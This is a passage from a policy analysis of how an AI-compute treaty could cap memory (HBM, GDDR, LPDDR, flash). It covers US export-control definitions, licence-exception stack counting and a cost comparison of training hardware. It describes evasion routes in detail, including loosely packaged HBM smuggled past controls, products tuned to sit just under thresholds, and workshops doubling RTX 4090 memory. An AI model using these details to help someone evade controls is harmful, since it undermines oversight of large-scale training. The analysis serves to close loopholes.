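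Area is easier to manipulate. The exporter has to use the area of the package, so putting the same memory in a larger package lowers its density. A slow HBM2 stack in a package of 11 by 12 mm would have a density of 1.9 and fall outside the entry. An HBM3E stack would need a package more than 22 mm on each side, which is awkward but possible if the package is a carrier that the buyer plans to open. The bureau might treat that as evasion, but a treaty could avoid the argument by using the area of the stack itself whenever the memory is stacked.

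The rule's threshold for capacity per square millimetre does not separate HBM3E from phone memory, although such a test might seem more natural for a cap in gigabytes. The rule uses this threshold, 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, to identify factories that make advanced DRAM. A 24 GB stack of HBM3E has about 1.7 and a 16 GB package of phone memory has about 0.7, so both exceed it. The note that explains the calculation also mistakenly refers to gigabytes. Anyone who followed it without converting would get 0.22 for the HBM3E stack and conclude that it was below the threshold.

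The control on HBM, entry 3A090.c, was still in place in late 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of a rule published on 19 November, mentions it as an existing entry.

### Counting stacks in and out of a packaging plant

The licence exception is useful to a treaty drafter because it already requires companies to count stacks. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, the chip's designer must buy the memory directly from the seller, who must ship it directly to the packaging plant. If the plant's owner is from outside the United States and certain allied countries, the plant must send the finished chips back to the seller, who then checks that they contain as many units of HBM as it shipped.

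A discrepancy of more than 1% stops further shipments until the seller resolves it. If the seller can't, it has 60 days from finding the discrepancy to report it to the bureau.

One percent is a large margin for a treaty with a low limit. Out of 100,000 stacks of 24 GB, a plant could lose 1,000 without raising an alarm. Those 1,000 stacks would hold 24,000 GB, nearly nineteen times the 1,280 GB that MIRI's draft would allow outside declared facilities.

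Yet the same margin may be too small for plants that follow the rules. The seller counts only the memory in finished chips, and some chips fail during packaging. At the 70% success rate that AI Frontiers assumes for Chinese production, 30,000 of the 100,000 stacks would end up in faulty chips. Even a 98% success rate would leave a gap of 2,000 stacks. A treaty would have to count the stacks in faulty chips too, and have inspectors watch them being destroyed, because buyers in China have already recovered stacks from finished packages.

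Stacks bought before the count begins are a bigger problem. Chinese companies bought about 13 million Samsung stacks before the US export control took effect, 7 million of them in the final month, according to AI Frontiers. At eight per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Counting stacks only as they leave the factory would miss all of these, so a treaty would also have to require each country to declare its existing stock.

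### HBM already packaged with a processor

A cap that copied 3A090.c in full would count almost no memory, because the entry excludes HBM that shares a package with a processor if processing is the package's "dominant function". Nearly all the HBM in a data centre is in such packages. For example, the counted memory of the server with eight MI325X chips would fall from 2,048 GB to zero.

The exclusion makes sense for export control. The bureau wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying loose stacks for their own AI chips, and it relies on other entries to control finished chips. Those entries cover chips based on arithmetic speed, regardless of memory, starting at a "total processing performance" of 1,600. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a chip with a tenth of its speed could carry any amount of HBM without needing a licence under those entries.

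Traders reportedly used this gap. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory after import. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the trade was continuing. By February 2026, according to AI Frontiers, SemiAnalysis judged that it had stopped, because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal. Those revenues are only indirect evidence, and traders still have an incentive to use the gap.

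Read strictly, the exclusion may not cover those packages. If a cheap processor is included only to get expensive memory through customs, arithmetic is hardly the package's dominant function. But the rule provides no way to measure dominance, and a customs officer has to decide quickly. A numerical test, such as gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent of computing speed, would be easier to apply. A chip with 96 GB of HBM and a hundredth of an H100's speed would have 9,600 GB per H100-equivalent, compared with 194 GB for an MI325X.

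Custom base dies may make it harder to distinguish memory stacks from processors. Under the rule, a base die, the logic die under each stack, does not turn the stack into a processor if it only controls and connects the memory. Patel and colleagues expect HBM4 to bring base dies designed for particular customers, and they discuss placing arithmetic circuits under the memory. A stack with such circuits would be partly a processor, and its maker could claim the exclusion.

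A temporary licence also covers HBM inside products that are not advanced computing chips, and allows those products to be used in any destination. The bureau issued it because some HBM goes into consumer electronics. The licence expires on 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

US law does address packaged HBM in one place, a 2025 rule on chip factories. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff, one way to do so for a chip shipped in 2027 is to show that the packaged chip contains no HBM and has fewer than 35 billion transistors. The rule thus uses HBM as a warning sign about the whole chip, which is closer to what a treaty needs. But when the bureau set a threshold for data centres in November 2026, it again used processing performance alone, with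 a limit of 12 million in total, or roughly 760 H100s.

The simplest solution for a treaty is to count loose HBM stacks at the factory and packaged HBM at the site, and to drop the exclusion from both counts.

### Stacked memories at the edge of the definition

A definition could identify HBM by its name, the JEDEC standard, its structure or its bandwidth density. The table compares how these tests classify memories that resemble HBM. The structure test covers two or more DRAM dies joined by through-silicon vias (TSVs), and the density test covers any memory above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, without the exclusion for packaged memory.

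| Memory | Name | JEDEC HBM standard | Structure | Density | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM bonded directly onto logic | No | No | Only with two or more DRAM layers | Probably, but hard to measure | Sold in a mining chip; announced for AI |
| Huawei's HiBL 1.0 | Yes, while Huawei calls it HBM | Unclear | Probably | Close to the line | Planned for early 2026 |
| Stacked DDR5 for servers | No | No | Yes | No | On sale |
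| Wide stacked LPDDR for phones | No | No | Depends on the design | Depends on package size | In development |
| High-bandwidth flash | No | No | No, because it is not DRAM | Yes | First samples planned for late 2026 |

Density does best overall, but it needs help with some of these cases.

**DRAM bonded onto logic.** A chipmaker can bond a DRAM wafer directly to a logic wafer, with very short connections across the whole surface, instead of placing memory beside the processor. The Jasminer X4, a Chinese chip for mining Ethereum, used this method several years ago, and the start-up d-Matrix has announced an AI chip with DRAM stacked on top. There may be only one layer of DRAM, which is not a stack in the usual sense. Its bandwidth density should be high, but before bonding the DRAM has no working connection whose bandwidth an inspector could measure. After bonding it is part of a processor,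 so the US entry would exclude it. A treaty could cover this memory by counting all DRAM in the same package as an accelerator, however the maker attaches it.

In September 2025, Huawei announced two types of its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HiBL 1.0 gives a chip 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s, and HiZQ 2.0 gives it 144 GB and 4 TB/s. Huawei scheduled chips with HiBL for early 2026 and chips with HiZQ for the end of that year. A month before the announcement, Patel and colleagues had found that Huawei's suppliers were still working at research scale. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT may make much of the memory.

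HiZQ would be above the density threshold in any plausible package. HiBL is less certain, because its density would exceed 2 only if its stacks covered less than 800 mm² altogether. Eight stacks of 100 mm² would have a density of exactly 2, which the US entry doesn't cover, while fewer stacks of that size would be safely above the threshold. The most important weakness in the number itself is that a company could build a large, cheap and fairly slow stacked memory just under it, and for training a model, HiBL's 128 GB would be nearly as useful as faster memory.

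**Stacked LPDDR and DDR.** Stacking alone is a poor test because phone memory often has several dies stacked in one package, connected by fine wires along their edges. Requiring through-silicon vias (TSVs) would exclude most of that memory, but the largest DDR5 modules for ordinary servers also use TSVs and would still count. The density test easily excludes those modules because their bandwidth density is less than 0.1 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

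A bandwidth threshold could also cover phone memory. Samsung is developing a wider form of LPDDR, intended for around 2028, with a bandwidth of more than 200 GB/s per stack. In a package smaller than 100 mm², it would exceed the US threshold of 2 GB/s per mm², and a treaty that tracked every such stack from the factory would also track phone parts. Raising the threshold to 3.3 GB/s per mm² would help, but it would also exempt the slower HBM2.

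A stack of high-bandwidth flash with a read speed of 1.6 TB/s would have a bandwidth density above 10 GB/s per mm² even if it covered 150 mm², so by density it belongs with HBM. But it may not count as "memory". The US note states that HBM "includes" DRAM chips above the line, which leaves open whether anything else can count, and a seller of flash would have a good argument that it can't. SanDisk planned its first samples for the second half of 2026. One 512 GB stack would hold about as much as 21 HBM3E stacks of 24 GB, so a cap on running models should name flash.

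A definition tied to the JEDEC standard either fails or leaves the answer unclear in each of the five cases. It would also change whenever the industry revised the standard. Patel and colleagues report that JEDEC has already raised the permitted stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres so that manufacturers could add more layers. A treaty that referred to "the current standard" would let a committee of the companies it regulates decide part of its scope.

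## Adding graphics memory and low-power memory

GDDR7 and LPDDR5X fall far below any density threshold suited to HBM, so a drafter who wants to count them has to name them or count DRAM in general. A treaty that counted only HBM would leave out large amounts of memory. In 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards from NVIDIA for over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026) reports that each card has 84 GB of GDDR7. Together the cards have about 252 million GB, as much memory as 3.15 million H100s.

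NVIDIA can't deliver most of these cards. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported that it may fill 5% to 10% of the orders. By November, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the orders had doubled in value and that NVIDIA could fill only 1% of them. At the first orders' average price of about $11,700 per card, 1% of $70 billion still buys 60,000 cards with a total of 5 million GB of memory, enough for more than 3,900 sites to each reach the 1,280 GB that MIRI's draft allows.

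### How a limit on bandwidth changed NVIDIA's choice of memory

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. According to an NVIDIA filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

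Earlier limits allowed the H20 because they measured arithmetic speed, and the H20 performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of an H100's speed. Yet according to IFP, the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models. That lead almost exactly matches its advantage in memory bandwidth, since the H20's HBM delivers 4,000 GB/s and the H100's about 3,350 GB/s.

Intel told its Chinese clients the same month that its chips would need a licence if they reached 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output, or 1,700 GB/s of both together, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. These figures don't match NVIDIA's wording, because a chip that "matched" the H20 would need 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times Intel's DRAM figure. The government appears to have set the conditions in notices to individual companies,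 so outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts. NVIDIA's next step fits Intel's figures.

In May 2025, seven weeks after the notice, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) reported that NVIDIA's next card for China would use GDDR7 instead of the HBM originally planned. The released card, the RTX 6000D, has a bandwidth of about 1,398 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* shows that the board has four fewer memory chips than the standard RTX PRO 6000, which cuts its capacity from 96 GB to 84 GB and lowers its bandwidth by narrowing its connection to memory. The server edition of the standard card has a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s, and seven-eighths of that is 1,397 GB/s.

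NVIDIA also cut down a gaming card for China, the RTX 5090D V2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of the ordinary RTX 5090's 32 GB. The reduction mattered mainly for AI. Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the card only about 5% slower in games, and only at high resolutions.

Shortly before NVIDIA disclosed the notice, IFP proposed controlling chips like the H20 either by restricting data-centre AI chips packaged with controlled HBM or by adding memory bandwidth to the export limits. NVIDIA could have avoided the first restriction just by switching to GDDR. Because the government chose to limit bandwidth, NVIDIA had to switch to GDDR and also slow the memory down.

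That was a real gain for a cap on running models, because the RTX 6000D has about a third of the H20's bandwidth and so about a third of its maximum speed for a single user. It achieved very little for a cap on training, because the card kept 84 GB of memory against the H20's 96 GB. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests that export controls on memory bandwidth could give more precise control over training at scale. The RTX 6000D is a reason to doubt that a bandwidth limit would be enough without a capacity limit.

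### Whether graphics cards can train a large model

The usual objection to counting GDDR is that graphics cards are poorly suited to training AI models. They lack NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's data-centre chips, so they have to exchange data over the slower PCI Express slots, as heise's *Cat and mouse* points out about NVIDIA's cards for China.

A rough calculation suggests that the slower connection is a handicap but doesn't rule out training. Take twenty RTX PRO 5500 cards with 1,680 GB in total. The training state of an 80-billion-parameter model takes up 1,280 GB and leaves 20 GB per card for activations. With ZeRO splitting the state, each card has to fetch the 16-bit weights from the others twice per pass and exchange the gradients once, which is 3 × 160 = 480 GB. PCI Express moves at most 64 GB/s in each direction, so this takes 7.5 seconds. If each card works on 8,000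 tokens per pass, it has to perform

6 × 80 billion × 8,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The RTX PRO 5500 has the same core configuration as the RTX 5090, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Training normally uses 16-bit operations whose results are added up in 32 bits, and a 5090 performs about 210 trillion of these per second. At that rate, the arithmetic takes at least 18 seconds, more than twice as long as the transfers, and software can run the two at the same time. Cards spread over several servers would wait longer for each other, but arithmetic speed would probably still limit this cluster more than its connections would.

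The compute limit in MIRI's draft would cover such a site only once it passed 16 H100-equivalents. A card counts as 0.2 or 0.4 H100-equivalents, depending on whether inspectors use the mode above or a faster, less precise one, so an owner could install between 37 and 75 cards before passing the limit. If the treaty counted only HBM, those cards could hold the training state of 190 to 390 billion parameters, compared with the 80 billion that the memory limit allows. Exempting GDDR would therefore undo much of what MIRI gained by adding memory to its definition.

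### The January 2026 definition of DRAM bandwidth

US export law now has wording that covers GDDR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews certain chip exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, the chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter must meet further conditions on supply, security and testing.

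Total processing performance is essentially a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example of a qualifying chip, scores 1,307.4 × 16 ≈ 20,918 and has 6,000 GB/s of bandwidth. It qualifies by less than half a percent on processing performance and by about 8% on bandwidth.

The notes define total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM, whether or not the DRAM is in the same package. Their examples are HBM for "copackaged" DRAM and GDDR for DRAM outside the package. They don't mention LPDDR, but it counts because it is also DRAM and the two named kinds are only examples. SRAM and flash don't count because they aren't DRAM. Separate notes prevent double counting when a chip reaches memory over a link.

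Naming GDDR in the rule makes no practical difference at this threshold. Even at the fastest speed in the GDDR7 standard, the RTX PRO 6000 would reach only 3,072 GB/s, less than half the limit. Qualcomm's AI200 card, which uses LPDDR, has a memory bandwidth of 7,400 GB/s and would be over the limit if one chip uses all the memory on the card. The rule measures each chip separately, so a card that divided the same memory between two chips would be well under. A treaty that limits a whole site has to add together the bandwidth of all its chips.

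The rule treats capacity differently. It sets no limit on "copackaged DRAM capacity", but exporters have to report it and an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm it. The notes don't define the term. In its ordinary sense, an MI325X has 256 GB of copackaged capacity and an RTX PRO 5500 has none, so a memory cap that used this term would count little more than HBM.

A better definition of capacity would follow the one for bandwidth. A treaty could define an accelerator's total DRAM capacity as the combined capacity of all the DRAM chips that count towards its total DRAM bandwidth. That gives 256 GB for the MI325X, 84 GB for the RTX PRO 5500 and 768 GB for the AI200, and it avoids a separate argument about each new kind of memory.

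Part of the testing procedure is also worth copying. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip, and the applicant has to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. These rules would catch a board maker who quietly doubled the memory on an existing card, but not a workshop that added memory after the test.

The bureau's interim rule of November 2026 does not appear to have changed these terms. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers remote access to data centres, exports to five more countries, chip factories and the repeal of an older rule, and Morrison Foerster lists the same four subjects. But the interim rule amends part 748 of the export regulations, which contains the January definitions, so it is safer to copy them from the current text.

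Two bills in Congress have used the lower April 2025 figures. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would require a licence for chips with 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth or a sum of 1,700 GB/s. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) used the same numbers. Lawfare reports that Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from its annual defence bill after lobbying by the White House and NVIDIA. Many GDDR cards have close to 1,400 GB/s of bandwidth, so it matters a great deal which kinds of memory are included. Neither bill defines "total DRAM bandwidth", although both refer to the export list for the meaning of processing performance.

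### AI products without HBM

A rule that counted only HBM would miss other products besides NVIDIA's cards for China. The table lists the main AI products built on GDDR or LPDDR. For products that were not yet on general sale, the table gives the maker's schedule.

| Product | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Availability | Main reason for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 6000D | GDDR7 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | Launched in 2025 for China | US bandwidth limit |
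| NVIDIA RTX PRO 5500 | GDDR7 | 84 GB | 1,400 GB/s | Launched September 2026; very short supply | Probably the limit as well as price |
| NVIDIA Rubin CPX | GDDR7 | 128 GB | Not announced at launch | Announced in 2025 for the end of 2026 | Price |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR5X | 768 GB | 7,400 GB/s | Planned for 2026 | Price and capacity |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 160 to 480 GB | 684 to 1,500 GB/s (estimates) | Samples planned for late 2026 | Price and HBM shortage |
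| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | LPDDR4X | 96 GB | 408 GB/s | On sale | Price |

The RTX 6000D offers the strongest evidence that a rule determined the choice of memory, because TrendForce reported the switch from HBM and linked it to the new restrictions. The evidence is less clear for the RTX PRO 5500, which NVIDIA presents as an ordinary workstation card between two others in its range. But it has the same memory capacity as the RTX 6000D and nearly the same bandwidth, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes it as fully compliant with the US restrictions.

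Price is another reason to use GDDR instead of HBM. Heise reported that NVIDIA was aiming to charge $6,500 to $8,000 for its GDDR cards for China, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for an H20. Fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues. Rubin CPX shows how a company can save that money without giving up much performance. NVIDIA designed it to read long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched, so HBM's extra bandwidth would go largely unused.

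Huawei's card was on sale before the United States restricted HBM, so the restriction can't explain why it uses LPDDR. Qualcomm and Intel also chose LPDDR, though no export limit forced them to. AI products without HBM would exist under any treaty, but the RTX 6000D shows that an HBM-only limit would lead companies to make more of them.

The RTX 6000D's disappointing sales may have had causes other than a lack of demand for GDDR. Tom's Hardware reported that a gaming card available on the grey market cost half as much and ran the same models faster. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that China's internet regulator told companies in September 2025 to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. By then, several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands. The orders for the RTX PRO 5500 a year later are much better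 evidence of demand.

Graphics card prices also show how much buyers will pay for capacity. TechRadar found the RTX PRO 5500 listed at $17,999, while the RTX 5090, with the same core configuration but 52 GB less memory, launched at $1,999. The $16,000 difference is more than $300 per extra gigabyte, though part of it reflects the usual markup on professional cards and part reflects the shortage.

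### Desktop computers with one pool of memory

Widening the definition would mainly burden people who aren't training large models. Some desktop computers have a single pool of LPDDR that the CPU and the graphics processor share. Apple has sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB of this memory and a bandwidth of 819 GB/s. Three of these have 1,536 GB, which is over MIRI's limit of 1,280 GB. NVIDIA's DGX Spark has 128 GB, so an owner would need eleven to exceed the limit.

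The Macs would be far too slow for the training that the limit is meant to prevent. Each Mac's graphics processor performs around 30 trillion operations per second, so three amount to about 0.1 H100-equivalents. Their memory could hold the training state of 96 billion parameters, but a full training run for an 80-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²³ operations, which would take the three Macs about 540 years at half their maximum speed.

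Someone could in principle link thousands of Macs. A thousand such groups would finish in about half a year if they could exchange data fast enough, but at launch prices of nearly $10,000 per machine they would cost almost $30 million. H100s with the same total speed would cost about $3 million and could be spread over six sites, each within both of the draft's limits, though the Macs would provide more memory per site.

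The term "copackaged DRAM capacity" also works badly for shared memory. Apple mounts the LPDDR in the same package as its processor, so a cap that used the term would count all 512 GB of a Mac Studio but none of the memory on an RTX PRO 5500. Exempting shared memory as "CPU memory" isn't a good solution either, because it would exempt the shared memory of AMD's MI300A, a serious AI chip.

### Ways to leave desktops out

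A drafter could count memory only if it is fast enough, the seller markets the product for a certain use, or the site has enough processing speed. The table shows how versions of these tests apply to groups of machines that each have more than 1,280 GB of memory.

| Machines | Total DRAM | At least 1,000 GB/s per processor | Sold for data centres | Sold for AI | At least 1 H100-equivalent at the site |
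|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 512 GB Mac Studios | 1,536 GB | Exempt | Exempt | Counted | Exempt (about 0.1) |
| Sixteen RTX PRO 5500 | 1,344 GB | Counted | Exempt | Probably counted | Counted (3 to 7) |
| Fourteen Atlas 300I Duo | 1,344 GB | Exempt | Counted | Counted | Counted (about 2) |
| Three Crescent Island cards with 480 GB | 1,440 GB | Depends on final bandwidth | Counted | Counted | Depends on arithmetic speed |

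A bandwidth floor of 1,000 GB/s separates the Macs from NVIDIA's graphics cards, but it exempts Huawei's card and perhaps Intel's. It also covers server CPUs such as AMD's Venice. The AI OVERWATCH Act's threshold of 1,400 GB/s would otherwise cover such CPUs too, so the act excludes CPUs that are not "graphics processing units or similar products". The floor would have to rise as desktops improve. Chipmakers could also design products to stay just under it, and the RTX 6000D came to market within 2 GB/s of the last such limit.

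If the cap used bandwidth divided by capacity, a board maker could escape the count by adding memory. At 684 GB/s, a Crescent Island card would score 4.3 with 160 GB and 1.4 with 480 GB. The ratio might seem fairer because it separates a Mac Studio, which can read all of its memory only 1.6 times a second, from an RTX PRO 5500, which can do so nearly 17 times. But the 480 GB card would score lower than the Mac, and a cap on training should not give a card a lower score for having more memory.

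Both bills in Congress exclude chips and products that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. That would protect nearly all desktop owners, but it could also exempt the RTX PRO 5500. NVIDIA sells that card as a "Workstation Edition" (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*), and three of China's largest internet companies have ordered it by the million. Sellers have an incentive to choose a label that avoids the rule. If an exemption is politically necessary, it should depend on where the cards are, not on how NVIDIA describes them.

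A test based on whether a product is sold for AI would have the opposite result. It would cover workstation cards, since NVIDIA advertises a 72 GB version of its RTX PRO 5000 for AI on the desktop. It would also cover the Macs, since Apple has advertised that a Mac Studio can hold a language model with more than 600 billion parameters. Nearly every computer maker now mentions AI in its marketing.

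A minimum processing speed works best for a cap on training, because memory is of little use for training without processing power. If the memory limit applied only to sites with at least 1 H100-equivalent, the three Macs would be exempt and NVIDIA's and Huawei's cards would count. The minimum should apply to the whole site rather than to each device, because otherwise an owner could put slow, exempt machines beside fast accelerators and use them as extra memory.

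The exemption would cover a room of about thirty 512 GB Macs, which have more than 15,000 GB but only 0.9 H100-equivalents. An evader would need about eighteen such rooms to match the computing power of one site at the compute limit, and would pay about ten times as much for it. That gap is tolerable in a treaty meant to make secret training expensive and conspicuous. The floor would still require some innocent owners to register, such as an animation studio with seventy ordinary desktops. If each desktop had 64 GB of shared memory and a graphics processor half as fast as the Mac Studio's, the studio would have 4,480 GB and just over 1 H100-equivalent.

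## Graphics cards rebuilt with more memory

A register that lists graphics cards by model can understate a site's memory, because workshops rebuild gaming cards with about twice their original memory. The best-documented example is the RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card before the RTX 5090. It left the factory with 24 GB, but buyers in China and Russia can get one with 48 GB.

### Who rebuilds the cards, and what it costs

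The RTX 4090's own circuit board has room for memory on one side only. A workshop moves the processor and the twelve memory chips to a new board with room on both sides, adds twelve more chips, and installs altered firmware, the built-in software that controls the card. Tom's Hardware priced the parts when a Russian technician known as VIK-on demonstrated the conversion. The new board and its cooler cost about $142, and each 2 GB memory chip cost $24. The extra 24 GB therefore costs

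142 + 12 × 24 = $430,

or about $18 per gigabyte. Moving from an RTX 5090 to an RTX PRO 5500 costs more than $300 per extra gigabyte. Memory has become more expensive since VIK-on's conversion, and a workshop also has to pay for skilled labour, but the gap still leaves plenty of room for profit. VIK-on didn't even buy the extra chips, but took them from broken cards.

Finished cards sell for about $3,320 in China, according to the same report. Uniko's Hardware (2025) found a liquid-cooled version there for 25,999 yuan, or about $3,600. A Russian workstation and server shop asked $4,400 for the card described in Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. The YouTuber who took that card apart traced it to Peladin, a Chinese maker of small PCs and graphics cards. Reporters for Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) visited much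 smaller businesses in China, independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead cards and build versions with more memory than NVIDIA's own.

The practice is older than the RTX 4090. The RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 card, can be upgraded from 11 GB to 22 GB on its original board because denser chips fit the same positions. A repair shop in the United Arab Emirates openly offers this upgrade to customers worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM*. TechPowerUp found upgraded cards on eBay for $499, when ordinary ones cost $300 to $400.

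Nobody seems to have published a count of altered cards. Uniko's Hardware identified about three board designs for the 48 GB card in early 2025 and concluded that sellers were already shipping it in quantity. Niederste-Berg reports in *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* that sellers in China also offer large numbers of RTX 4080 cards with 32 GB, twice the original amount. The range of competing designs and models suggests a real industry, but it doesn't show whether that industry has produced ten thousand cards or a million.

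### Whether workshops also alter the newest cards

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a Shenzhen manufacturer was offering an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory, three times the original 32 GB, for $3,888 (*China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*). The article also lists a 32 GB RTX 5080 among the modified cards Chinese factories have already produced.

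The price of the 96 GB card is a reason for doubt, because the seller was asking less than an unaltered RTX 5090 cost. The cheapest one in the United States cost more than $5,000 that month, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026).

Another 96 GB card appeared in November, inside a PC listed on the Chinese marketplace Goofish. The seller dealt only with businesses and showed a placeholder price of $900,000, according to TecStudio's *RTX 5090 modificada aparece à venda com 96 GB de memória* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) lists the card's parts as an RTX 5090 processor and sixteen 3 GB memory chips. Those chips hold only 48 GB, so the card would need another sixteen on the back. VIK-on believes the card is based on the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, a workstation card that comes with 96 GB. Either way,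 a register that recorded it as an ordinary RTX 5090 would undercount its memory by 64 GB.

Most of the RTX 5090s that workshops take apart may keep their original memory. In October 2026, a leaked video showed Chinese workers moving the cards' chips to boards that fit into servers. *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that Tom's Hardware estimated from the footage that workshops convert thousands of cards a day. But *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip* (Nguyễn, 2026) explains that the workers move the original 32 GB along with the processor. A count of memory by model name would therefore still be right for these cards. The estimate shows how much rebuilding capacity may exist, but it isn't evidence that thousands of cards a day gain memory.

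| Card | Original memory | Altered memory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB | 22 GB | Open repair service and sales on eBay |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 48 GB | Press reports |
| RTX 4080 and 4080 Super | 16 GB | 32 GB | Many offers in China |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 GB | Teardowns, tests and sales in two countries |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | Press reports |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 96 GB | Two doubtful listings |
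| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 128 GB | One "prototype" priced at $13,000 |

Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* is the source for the 128 GB card in the last row. Even with memory chips on both sides of the board, the card would need 4 GB chips, which have more capacity than those on the RTX PRO 6000.

### What doubling the memory changes

An altered RTX 4090 has twice the memory capacity of the original but the same bandwidth. Each chip on the back of the board shares the connections of a chip on the front, so the processor still has 384 connections at 21 gigabits per second each, for a total of 1,008 GB/s. The processor is also unchanged. In the teardown, the card worked with NVIDIA's ordinary drivers and ran at a fairly steady 2.7 GHz during half an hour of heavy work, though its fan reached 65 decibels. Wccftech, reporting on a test of a 48 GB card,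 recommends it only for AI work, not games.

A model with 32 billion parameters stored at one byte each has 32 GB of weights, which don't fit on the original card but fit on the altered one and leave 16 GB for the KV cache. If the model has 64 layers, and its keys and values are the same size per layer as in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, each token adds 0.26 MB to the cache, so there is room for about 60,000 tokens. The card's memory bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s limits it to 1,008 ÷ 32 ≈ 31 tokens per second.

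Two ordinary RTX 4090s could also hold this model, with twice the ceiling. Someone with one ordinary card could instead compress the weights to four bits each, 16 GB in total, and accept some loss of quality.

Cards rebuilt with more memory require a correction to a limit set in gigabytes, but not to one set in GB/s. A rebuilt card can hold the training state of 3 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

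### Counting by name, by chip or by device

Suppose a site has 47 altered RTX 4090s. Even in its faster, less precise mode, each card performs only about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the site has 15.7 H100-equivalents and stays below the compute limit in MIRI's draft. Counting by model name gives 1,128 GB of memory, which is also below the limit of 1,280 GB, but the cards actually have 2,256 GB. That is enough to hold the training state of a model with 141 billion parameters. At the Chinese price, the cards would cost about $156,000.

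Model names can also overstate memory. Repairers sometimes disable faulty memory to keep a card working, and Tom's Hardware mentions RTX 3090s with 20 GB instead of 24 GB. Counting such a card as 24 GB would be unfair to its owner but wouldn't weaken the treaty.

Seven of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of where chips are. Such a registry could correctly record every RTX 4090 processor without showing how much memory is attached to each one. Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer cards out of their analysis, but expect hardware progress and new training methods to make such cards more useful to someone evading a treaty.

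A factory count of memory chips would include the extra memory before it reached a workshop, but it would also include the memory for games consoles and, if it covered LPDDR, phones. A PlayStation 5 has 16 GB of GDDR6, so the 24 GB added to one RTX 4090 equals the memory in one and a half consoles. Inspectors would have to track the memory in tens of millions of consoles to notice a few thousand altered cards, and they would still miss chips salvaged from broken cards, such as those VIK-on used.

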